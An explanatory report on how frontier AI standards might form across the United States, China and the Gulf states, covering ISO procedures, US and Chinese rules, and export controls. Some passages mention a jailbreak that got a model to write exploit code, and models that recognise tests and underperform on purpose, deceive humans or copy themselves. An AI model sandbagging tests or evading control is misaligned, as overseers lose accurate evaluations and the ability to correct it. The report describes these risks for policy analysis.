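# How global standards for frontier AI might be formed across the United States, China and the Gulf states

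## What is a global standard for frontier AI, and how does one come into force?

A global standard for frontier AI would be a written specification of how developers test, secure and report on the most capable AI models. Companies and governments would accept it in every country that builds such models. No such standard exists in late 2026. The leading models come from companies under US or Chinese jurisdiction. The Gulf states, here mainly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, also build models and host large data centres, and nobody has authority over all of these countries. International bodies have written common specifications for other technologies for more than a century, and much of the debate about frontier AI concerns how far those bodies and their methods can be used for it.

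A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. Some authors define frontier models by danger instead. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper on government-backed bodies that test advanced models, counts highly capable models as frontier systems if they could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A model a year behind the leaders no longer meets this report's definition, but it may still meet the danger-based one if, for example, it could help someone hack into a power company.

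Few countries build such models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) put 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. In the same year, US institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13, with private firms accounting for 91% of the total. The Gulf states are part of the remainder on both measures, though the panel mentions the Emirati Falcon models among regional efforts. The computing figures count clusters by location, regardless of who rents them, and omit undisclosed ones. Even so, frontier development is concentrated enough that a standard would cover nearly all of it if a dozen or so companies in the United States and China accepted the rules, but would miss a large part if either country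 rejected them.

### Standard, commitment, law and treaty

People use the word "standard" for four kinds of text, which differ in who writes them and what happens to someone who ignores them.

A technical standard is a specification that a standards body writes and anyone may adopt. Ignoring it carries no penalty in itself, though customers may go elsewhere. A company commitment is a developer's promise about its own conduct, which the developer can change. The best-known examples are safety frameworks, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others state the levels of risk at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back. A law binds everyone within a jurisdiction and is enforced through courts and fines. It applies to companies abroad only if they want to sell in that jurisdiction. A treaty binds the states that join it, and normally binds a company only once the company's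 own government has passed a law to implement it.

A document's label is a poor guide to which of these it is. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 looks like law but works more like a commitment for developers. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that the order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release and expressly disclaims any licensing regime. Conversely, some of China's national standards are mandatory and have the force of law.

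The four can also be combined. A law can refer to a technical standard for its details, and a treaty can require states to prefer international standards over their own. Most realistic routes to a binding global standard involve a combination like these and usually begin with a technical text.

### How the formal bodies write a standard

Two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), do the largest share of formal standards work on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. Their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee, SC 42, that has handled AI since 2018. In September 2025, SC 42 had 49 participating members, which must vote, and 26 observers, which may comment and attend, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC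 42, 2025). More than 800 experts worked on its projects, of which 40 had been published and 61 were under way.

The joint ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out a general procedure with six stages. JTC 1 has a supplement with some variations.

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs in order to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote, normally for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting, and at least five members that each name experts |
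| Preparatory | Experts in a working group write a draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, on as many drafts as necessary | Consensus, as the committee's leadership judges it |
| Enquiry | All national bodies, inside or outside the committee, may vote for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
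| Approval | National bodies vote for six weeks on the final text; the chair may skip this if the enquiry draft needs no technical change | The same majorities as at enquiry |
| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the text within six weeks | |

Consensus in these rules means the absence of sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and under the Directives sustained opposition does not amount to a right of veto. Abstentions are not counted. At the enquiry and approval votes, a "no" without technical comments is not counted either, so a government that opposes a draft for political reasons must still raise a technical objection for its vote to count.

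If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted on a draft and nobody else did, 13 votes against would stop it. The United States and China voting against it together would fall 11 short. Neither could get a draft approved alone, and a country with no frontier developer has the same vote as the country with three-quarters of the counted computing power. Equal voting gives an ISO standard wide legitimacy, but it also means that the engineers who know most about the models have no special weight.

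Companies do have influence earlier, when the standard is being drafted. A company cannot join SC 42, but its engineers can take part through a national standards body. That body appoints experts to the working groups and forms its national position in a domestic committee of companies, universities, public agencies and consumer groups. In a working group, an engineer formally acts in a personal capacity and represents neither employer nor country. At meetings of the full committee, the same person may sit in a national delegation, where only the head of delegation votes. The rule on personal capacity does not remove commercial interest from the drafting, because employers still pay the engineers' salaries and a multinational company can have staff in several delegations at once. Non-profit organisations with broad membership can also become liaisons, which can comment and in some cases propose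 new work but cannot vote. ISO lists the OECD, the WTO and the benchmarking consortium MLCommons among SC 42's liaisons.

All this takes about three years. The Directives cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The meeting records of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) show that SC 42 set up an advisory group on what became ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, in October 2019 and approved the project plan in October 2020. The standard came out in December 2023, just over three years after that approval. The technology moves faster. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double between five and nine times during a 36-month project. SC 42's own planning also shows this difference in pace.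 In 2025 its working group on computational methods put a "potential AGI related topic" under the heading of five years or more, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

There are two quicker routes. A committee can issue a Technical Specification on a subject still under development, which requires a two-thirds majority in a single eight-week ballot. For urgent needs, it can publish a Publicly Available Specification by simple majority, including one that an outside organisation has already published. A Publicly Available Specification lasts at most six years unless the committee converts it into something more permanent, and it may not conflict with an existing International Standard. This second route looks more promising for frontier AI, because a small expert group could write the text at its own speed and ask the national bodies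 only to adopt it.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Its standardisation arm, ITU-T, issues standards called Recommendations. Companies can pay to join, which lets them submit drafts and comment. A routine technical text passes after a four-week comment period if nobody raises a substantive objection. Governments decide on texts with policy or regulatory implications. 70% of those that reply must agree to consider the text, and it then passes only if no state's delegation at the deciding meeting opposes it. A frontier AI standard would almost certainly have policy implications, so any government at that meeting could block it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports a common complaint that ITU's loose procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and adds that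 some major US companies have left. ITU's Study Group 21 is still working on benchmarks for AI.

At the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association with its headquarters in New York, individuals or companies vote, depending on the project, and countries do not. For a draft to pass, at least 75% of the voting group must return ballots, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes must be yes. This process suits companies that don't want to wait for diplomats. But the participants come disproportionately from the United States, so an IEEE standard on frontier AI is awkward to present as neutral in Beijing.

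### Industry-led and state-guided delegations

The United States and China take part in the same committees but organise their participation in opposite ways. The fullest comparison is in *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024), a Brookings Institution report by a former general counsel of the US Commerce Department.

Industry leads standards work in the United States. The US member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), an independent non-profit, and companies decide which projects their engineers work on. The federal government, mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), brings people together, funds research and takes part as one interested party among others. The national standards strategy keeps a larger role for government in matters of "risk, security, and resilience", a phrase Kerry wants Washington to read narrowly. Even a narrow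 reading would cover frontier AI standards, since the dangers they address, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, are national security matters.

In China, the state guides standards work. The country's ISO member is the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, and ministries lead in the sectors they administer. Companies still do most of the technical drafting, but officials organise the companies and set priorities under Communist Party leadership. The State Council's 2021 standards strategy named AI a key area, promised incentives for taking part in international committees, and called for standards partnerships through the Belt and Road Initiative and the BRICS group of large emerging economies.

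Kerry argues, however, that China cannot steer a committee at will. Participants in international committees said that their Chinese colleagues were often constructive, and that attempts to manipulate the process mostly failed because weak proposals were rejected. These participants have some reason to think well of their own procedures, and their accounts mostly concern telecommunications and other fields where engineering settles many disputes. The distribution of offices in SC 42 does not suggest Chinese dominance either. ANSI runs the secretariat, an American chairs the committee until the end of 2027, and in late 2024 China held the convenorship of one of the five working groups.

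The American model has its own weakness in that it works only if companies choose to take part, whereas a Chinese ministry can tell a company to send someone. Kerry describes companies' reluctance to divert scientists and engineers into standards work and proposes tax credits to overcome it. The reluctance is presumably greater at a frontier developer, where a few hundred people may understand the newest models and all of them are busy.

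### How a voluntary text gains force

Compliance with a published ISO standard is voluntary until someone with power over a company makes it a condition of something the company wants.

Legislators can give a standard legal force by referring to it in a law. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write "harmonised standards", and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to have met the corresponding part of the Act. The European bodies often adopt ISO/IEC texts, sometimes with changes, so a document that SC 42 drafted can end up setting the terms of access to the European market. American states do this too. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework as benchmarks for judging a company's risk programme. The drawback is that the law then depends on the committee's timetable.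 The Commission cited late standards as a main reason when it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and in 2026 the EU settled on a delay of 16 months.

Governments can apply a standard through public purchasing without new legislation. A defence ministry or health service can write the standard into its tender, and a developer that wants the contract must comply. Private contracts can also require compliance. A bank may demand a certificate from its AI supplier, an insurer may ask for one before it covers the bank, and a seller of chips or cloud capacity may make compliance a term of sale. Contracts apply across borders more easily than laws do, because a buyer in Riyadh can impose a condition on a seller in California. But a contract binds only its parties, and a model that a developer uses only internally has no buyer to set conditions.

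Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, where such standards exist or are nearly complete. A regulation that follows an international standard for a legitimate purpose, such as safety, is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all belong to the WTO, so this is one of the few existing obligations on the subject that they share.

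The rule has several limits. A member may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate purpose, and the agreement lists national security as one such purpose. The rule covers only products, and it is debatable whether a model that users reach through the internet is a product or a service. It also doesn't oblige a country to regulate AI. The most important part for frontier AI may be the agreement's definition of an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that an arrangement that new members could join only by invitation was not an international standardising body. Even an excellent frontier standard written by a closed group of companies or allied governments could therefore have no standing under this rule until ISO or another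 open body adopted it.

### What a frontier standard would have to contain

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* sorts standards by purpose into standards for terminology, processes and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. SC 42 and similar bodies began with terminology and then moved to management. A standard for frontier models would need a good deal of measurement and testing, the areas with the least published work.

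Such a standard would first have to define which models it covers. The amount of computation used in training is easy to count, but it is a poor proxy for danger, particularly as methods become more efficient. Measured capability is a better indicator, but a developer can determine it only after building the model. The standard would then have to specify which capabilities to test, which tools the model can use during testing, and who runs the tests. According to the United Nations panel, testing is hard because models may have memorised the answers to public tests, score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, and may recognise that they are being tested and deliberately perform worse.

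Risk thresholds would set the test results at which a developer must add safeguards, inform someone or hold a model back. Leading developers already set their own thresholds, but the panel notes that they do so without standardised evaluation or outside verification. Two companies can therefore both report a model below "high" risk and mean different things. The standard would also have to cover the security of model weights, the files of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards, and no one can recall the copy. Rules on incident reports would define what counts as an incident, how fast a developer must report it and to whom. Rules on audits would determine who may inspect a developer and how much they may see, which matters because government experts at present mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

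ISO/IEC 42001 addresses most of these subjects but settles almost none of them. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and their impact on people, treats those risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and documentation, and the organisation may leave one out if it records a justification.

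| Subject | What a frontier standard would have to fix | What ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | A dividing line, by training computation or capability | No line: it applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI |
| Evaluations | Named capabilities, test conditions and testers | Verification and validation by methods the organisation chooses |
| Risk thresholds | Common levels, each with its consequence | Risk criteria that the organisation sets for itself |
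| Security of model weights | Degrees of protection matched to capability | Nothing specific to weights |
| Incident reports | Definition, deadline and recipient | A plan for telling users about incidents |
| Audits | Auditors' independence, access and right to publish | Internal audits, with outside certification as an option |

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore attests that a company has a working procedure for managing AI risk. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. A company selling software for sorting job applications could hold the same certificate. The certificate does not show whether a company's newest model can design a pathogen.

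The standard can still be useful for frontier AI. Its companion, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, so auditors already have common rules to build on. SC 42 has also begun projects on incident reporting, generative AI risks and the testing of AI systems. In its plan for AI standards, summarised in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, NIST likewise treats shared testing practices and incident response plans as urgent and ready for standardisation, but it says methods for interpreting a model's inner workings need more basic science first. Common risk thresholds are harder to standardise than any of these. Engineers can agree on how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, but how much help is too much is a decision about acceptable risk, and governments have seldom left such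 decisions to engineers.

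## How do the rules for frontier developers differ between the United States and China?

The United States and China both check some AI models before public release, but they look for different things and have different powers to act on what they find. The US Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The federal government invites developers to submit models for testing, and three states have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. China requires companies to register generative AI services before launch, after a security assessment that mainly covers the content the services generate. Chinese institutions have also written detailed but non-binding guidance on weapons and loss of control.

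### Federal testing in the United States

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

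The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no interval before release to the public. Its clause against licensing also rules out using these provisions to require approval before release.

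Only cyber capabilities count towards designation, so a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, describes this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security. The order included no new funding, and the briefing warns that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

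The administration finished the framework in August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. Most public information about it comes from unnamed people who attended White House briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This lets testers see roughly what users will get, but leaves the developer little time to retrain a model that does badly.

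This secrecy makes the federal system hard to use as a model for a global standard, because a foreign regulator cannot adopt a threshold that it is not allowed to read. There may still be good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability, since the test questions could help an attacker.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has much of the US government's practical experience with testing. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That month, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so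 that testers can measure the model's own capabilities.

CAISI needs the developers' consent for this access and cannot stop a release. It is also a small office for this work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could politicise the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name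 remains more familiar. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In September 2026, six companies also signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside audits. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

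### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The binding American rules written for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

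California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

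California requires all frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include basic details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish a safety framework, which must include an explanation of how they take account of national and international standards. If ISO published a standard on frontier models, the framework would therefore have to cover it without any change to Californian law. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to notify an authority that can act. The office also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that developers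 use only internally.

A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. A large developer can also incur the penalty by failing to follow its own published framework, which may be the law's more useful feature. California has made companies' commitments legally binding without writing them itself. A developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

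New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It gives large developers less time to report a critical safety incident, at 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state has already opened registration for the companies concerned, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

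Developers can release a model without approval from any of the three states. They decide for themselves whether a risk is acceptable, and state officials mostly find out afterwards whether they kept their commitments.

### How export controls took two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order disclaiming any licensing regime, the Commerce Department used an older power to much greater effect, barring Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version of its new model. Anthropic had released both versions on June 9, 2026, three days before the ban. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

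The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

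Anthropic's own tests suggested that the danger was small. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the ban kept very little from foreign attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check it. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

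On June 26 the US government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick added that the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. OpenAI meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

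The clause against licensing in Executive Order 14409 applies only to the section that contains it, and export law separately authorizes the Commerce Department to restrict foreign access to models. A developer can refuse the voluntary review, but it knows that the same government can abruptly cut off its foreign sales. This power is also crude because it targets who uses a model, so it doesn't address misuse by Americans or a model that escapes its developer's control.

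The episode also exposed the lack of a common standard. Anthropic complained that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge the seriousness of a "jailbreak", a method of getting round safeguards. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. With such a scale, the government could have announced in advance what score would justify a ban. In response to the affair, some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

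### Registration in China

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register before launch. In practice, this requirement covers any chatbot open to the general public.

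The company starts by testing its own service or hiring someone to do so. In 2024 TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published instructions for the test. The company assembles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test of refusals, the service must decline at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit is meant to stop companies from passing by refusing all sensitive questions. In November 2025 a national standard with the same general design replaced the 2024 document.

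The company submits its test results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews them and can put its own questions to the model before the national office makes the final decision. The service's name later appears on a public list, without the test results. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services.

The first group of TC260's 31 risks covers content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the political system and damage to the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. In the 2024 document, TC260 also advised providers to be careful with models that could deceive humans or copy themselves, and to watch for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it attached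 no test to that advice. A 90% pass rate would in any case be a poor measure for such dangers, because a model could pass while giving away a working weapon design once in ten attempts.

The CAC has stronger sanctions than any US state. It can order a company to correct or suspend its service, and get foreign services blocked if they break the rules. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, fines for the most serious failures to stop prohibited content reach 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. But the Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a very dangerous model and use it internally without registering it.

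China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, is the year's main binding change relevant to frontier risk. For the first time, the law includes an article on AI, which commits the state to better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law sets no capability threshold and does not require developers to test models for risks involving weapons or loss of control. Earlier rules on ethics review in science come closer to regulating development. Since December 2023, they have required an extra expert review of research on some highly autonomous decision systems and on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. Most frontier risks do not fall clearly within either category.

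### Chinese guidance on frontier risk

The more ambitious Chinese texts are voluntary. TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. It covers flaws in models, harms from their use, and wider effects on society. It discusses cyberattacks, the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that humans lose control of advanced AI. Preventing loss of control is one of its governing principles.

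The framework also proposes grading AI risks on five levels, from low to extremely severe, based on what people use a system for, how capable it is and how widely they use it. The same model could thus be low-risk in a small translation service and high-risk in a power grid. This makes sense for applications, but it fits poorly with pre-release rules for general-purpose models, because nobody yet knows where people will use them. Regulators can apply California's computing threshold before a model's release, but it doesn't account for how people will use the model.

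In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is closer to the safety frameworks of American companies. It covers risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The framework sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers should never accept and "yellow lines" that act as early warnings. Developers place a model by considering where it will run, who or what could cause harm with it, and which capabilities would make that harm possible. A model below the yellow lines can go ahead with routine precautions, while one between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A model beyond a red line should not be released, and its development may have to stop.

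An engineer at a US laboratory would recognise nearly all of this. The weak point is adoption, because the text places no obligations on DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's leading developers.

China also has a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to. Like CAISI, it has no legal power to demand access to a model, but CAISI, unlike CnAISDA, has signed testing agreements with the leading US developers.

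### The two systems compared

| | US federal framework | US state laws | Chinese registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks | Cyber capabilities | Catastrophic harm from weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crime or loss of control (California's list) | Mainly political and other prohibited content, discrimination and violations of rights |
| Who tests | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | The developer, with annual outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | The company or an assessor it hires, then the CAC |
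| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before release, with reports after an incident | Before public launch |
| Who sees the results | The government, which may share them with the developer | The public sees frameworks and summaries; officials see incident reports | The CAC; the public sees only a list of registered services |
| What sanction | None in the framework, but Commerce can restrict foreign access | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California | Correction orders, fines, suspension or blocking |

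The American and Chinese lists of risks overlap more than the legal duties do. California's law, TC260's Framework 2.0 and the Shanghai framework all include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Experts from both countries could start writing common tests for these three risks now, without first agreeing on which dangers matter. However, only California addresses them in law. China covers them in guidance, and its binding assessment is largely about speech.

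The rules differ most clearly on political content. China requires every public chatbot in the country to uphold an official ideology. No US authority could do this, because the First Amendment protects speech from the government. A 2025 executive order directed US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality, but it applies only to government purchases. A common standard would have to leave out political content, and each government could keep its own rules on it. This looks feasible, since a test of whether a model helps with nerve agents does not depend on what the model says about Tiananmen Square.

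### A Chinese model downloaded in California

Suppose a company in Shanghai trains a model and posts its weights on a public website, and an engineer in California downloads them the same evening.

In China, the company does not have to register under the Interim Measures if it only posts the weights. If it also runs a chatbot on the model for the Chinese public, it must register that service and pass the security assessment. Another Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the weights must do the same, though the procedure may be lighter if the underlying model is already registered. None of these duties concerns users in California. Both frontier frameworks recommend that the developer test for dangerous capabilities before release, but it could decline without penalty.

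The United States also has few rules it can apply to the developer. The federal testing framework excludes open models, and the Chinese company has no agreement with CAISI. CAISI can still download the weights and test the model, but only after release. Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so they don't cover a model coming in. US restrictions on advanced chips may have made the model harder to train, but they don't impose any safety requirements on it.

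California's law, SB 53, might apply to the developer if the model was trained with enough computation. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations for each active parameter and each token, or word fragment, of training data. DeepSeek-V3, a prominent Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. The developer of a model trained with that much computation would have no obligations under SB 53, however capable the model was. Newer models may well use much more.

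If the Shanghai company's model did exceed the threshold, publishing its weights would count as deployment, and the company would have to publish a transparency report. If its revenue were above $500 million, it would also need a safety framework and have to report critical incidents. California might not be able to enforce these rules, because the state's attorney general would have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over the company and then collect the fine from Shanghai. Enforcement would be easier against a company with an office or paying customers in California than against one that had only published weights online.

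SB 53 places no duty on the engineer for downloading the model or on the website for hosting it. If the engineer's employer fine-tunes the model and sells the result, the employer is still not a frontier developer unless it used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations itself. SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone if it removed every safeguard. Ordinary law still applies to what people do with the model. Someone who uses it to break into a hospital's network commits a federal crime, and Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize such cases.

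For a model below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, no law in either country clearly required anyone to check before release whether it could help build a weapon. If a second company in Shanghai registered a chatbot built on the model, this would not close the gap, because the assessment mainly covers the chatbot's answers and happens after the model has been downloaded. The gap also exists for a small American open-weight model. A Californian court would easily have jurisdiction over its developer, but SB 53 would impose no requirement for the court to enforce.

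## What role do the Gulf states play, and whose rules do they follow?

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia matter to a frontier AI standard mainly as hosts, investors and buyers of chips. Their own models are well behind the frontier, and their own laws contain almost nothing on frontier risk. The most detailed rules their data centres follow are the conditions the US government attaches to American chips.

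Abu Dhabi and Riyadh can offer cheap power, land, quick permits and sovereign wealth funds that can commit billions with the approval of a few people. Other Middle Eastern countries matter less. Israel has strong AI researchers and start-ups, but far less spare energy and state capital than the Gulf. Iran is under US sanctions and cannot legally buy American AI chips.

### Developers, landlords and shareholders

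The most important Gulf company in AI is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Its subsidiary Core42 sells cloud computing. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models, and the emirate's AI university, MBZUAI, develops the K2 models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Humain runs data centres and offers ALLaM, an Arabic-language model.

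Gulf developers appear to be well behind the frontier in training computation. TII's Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2023. MBZUAI's K2-V2, from December 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb from the DeepSeek example, six operations per parameter and token, that implies about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a twentieth of California's threshold. The leading US developers had crossed that threshold by early 2025. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below it on estimated computation.

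K2 Think, one of the UAE's best-known models, did well on mathematics tests despite having only 32 billion parameters. MBZUAI and G42 released it in September 2025. They built it from Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and it ran on American chips. MBZUAI has since built a successor on its own model, K2-V2.

The Gulf states are much closer to the frontier as hosts of data centers than as developers of models. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which they billed as the largest outside the United States. Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Humain has a joint venture with the American companies AMD and Cisco to build up to one gigawatt of capacity by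 2030, beginning with 100 megawatts.

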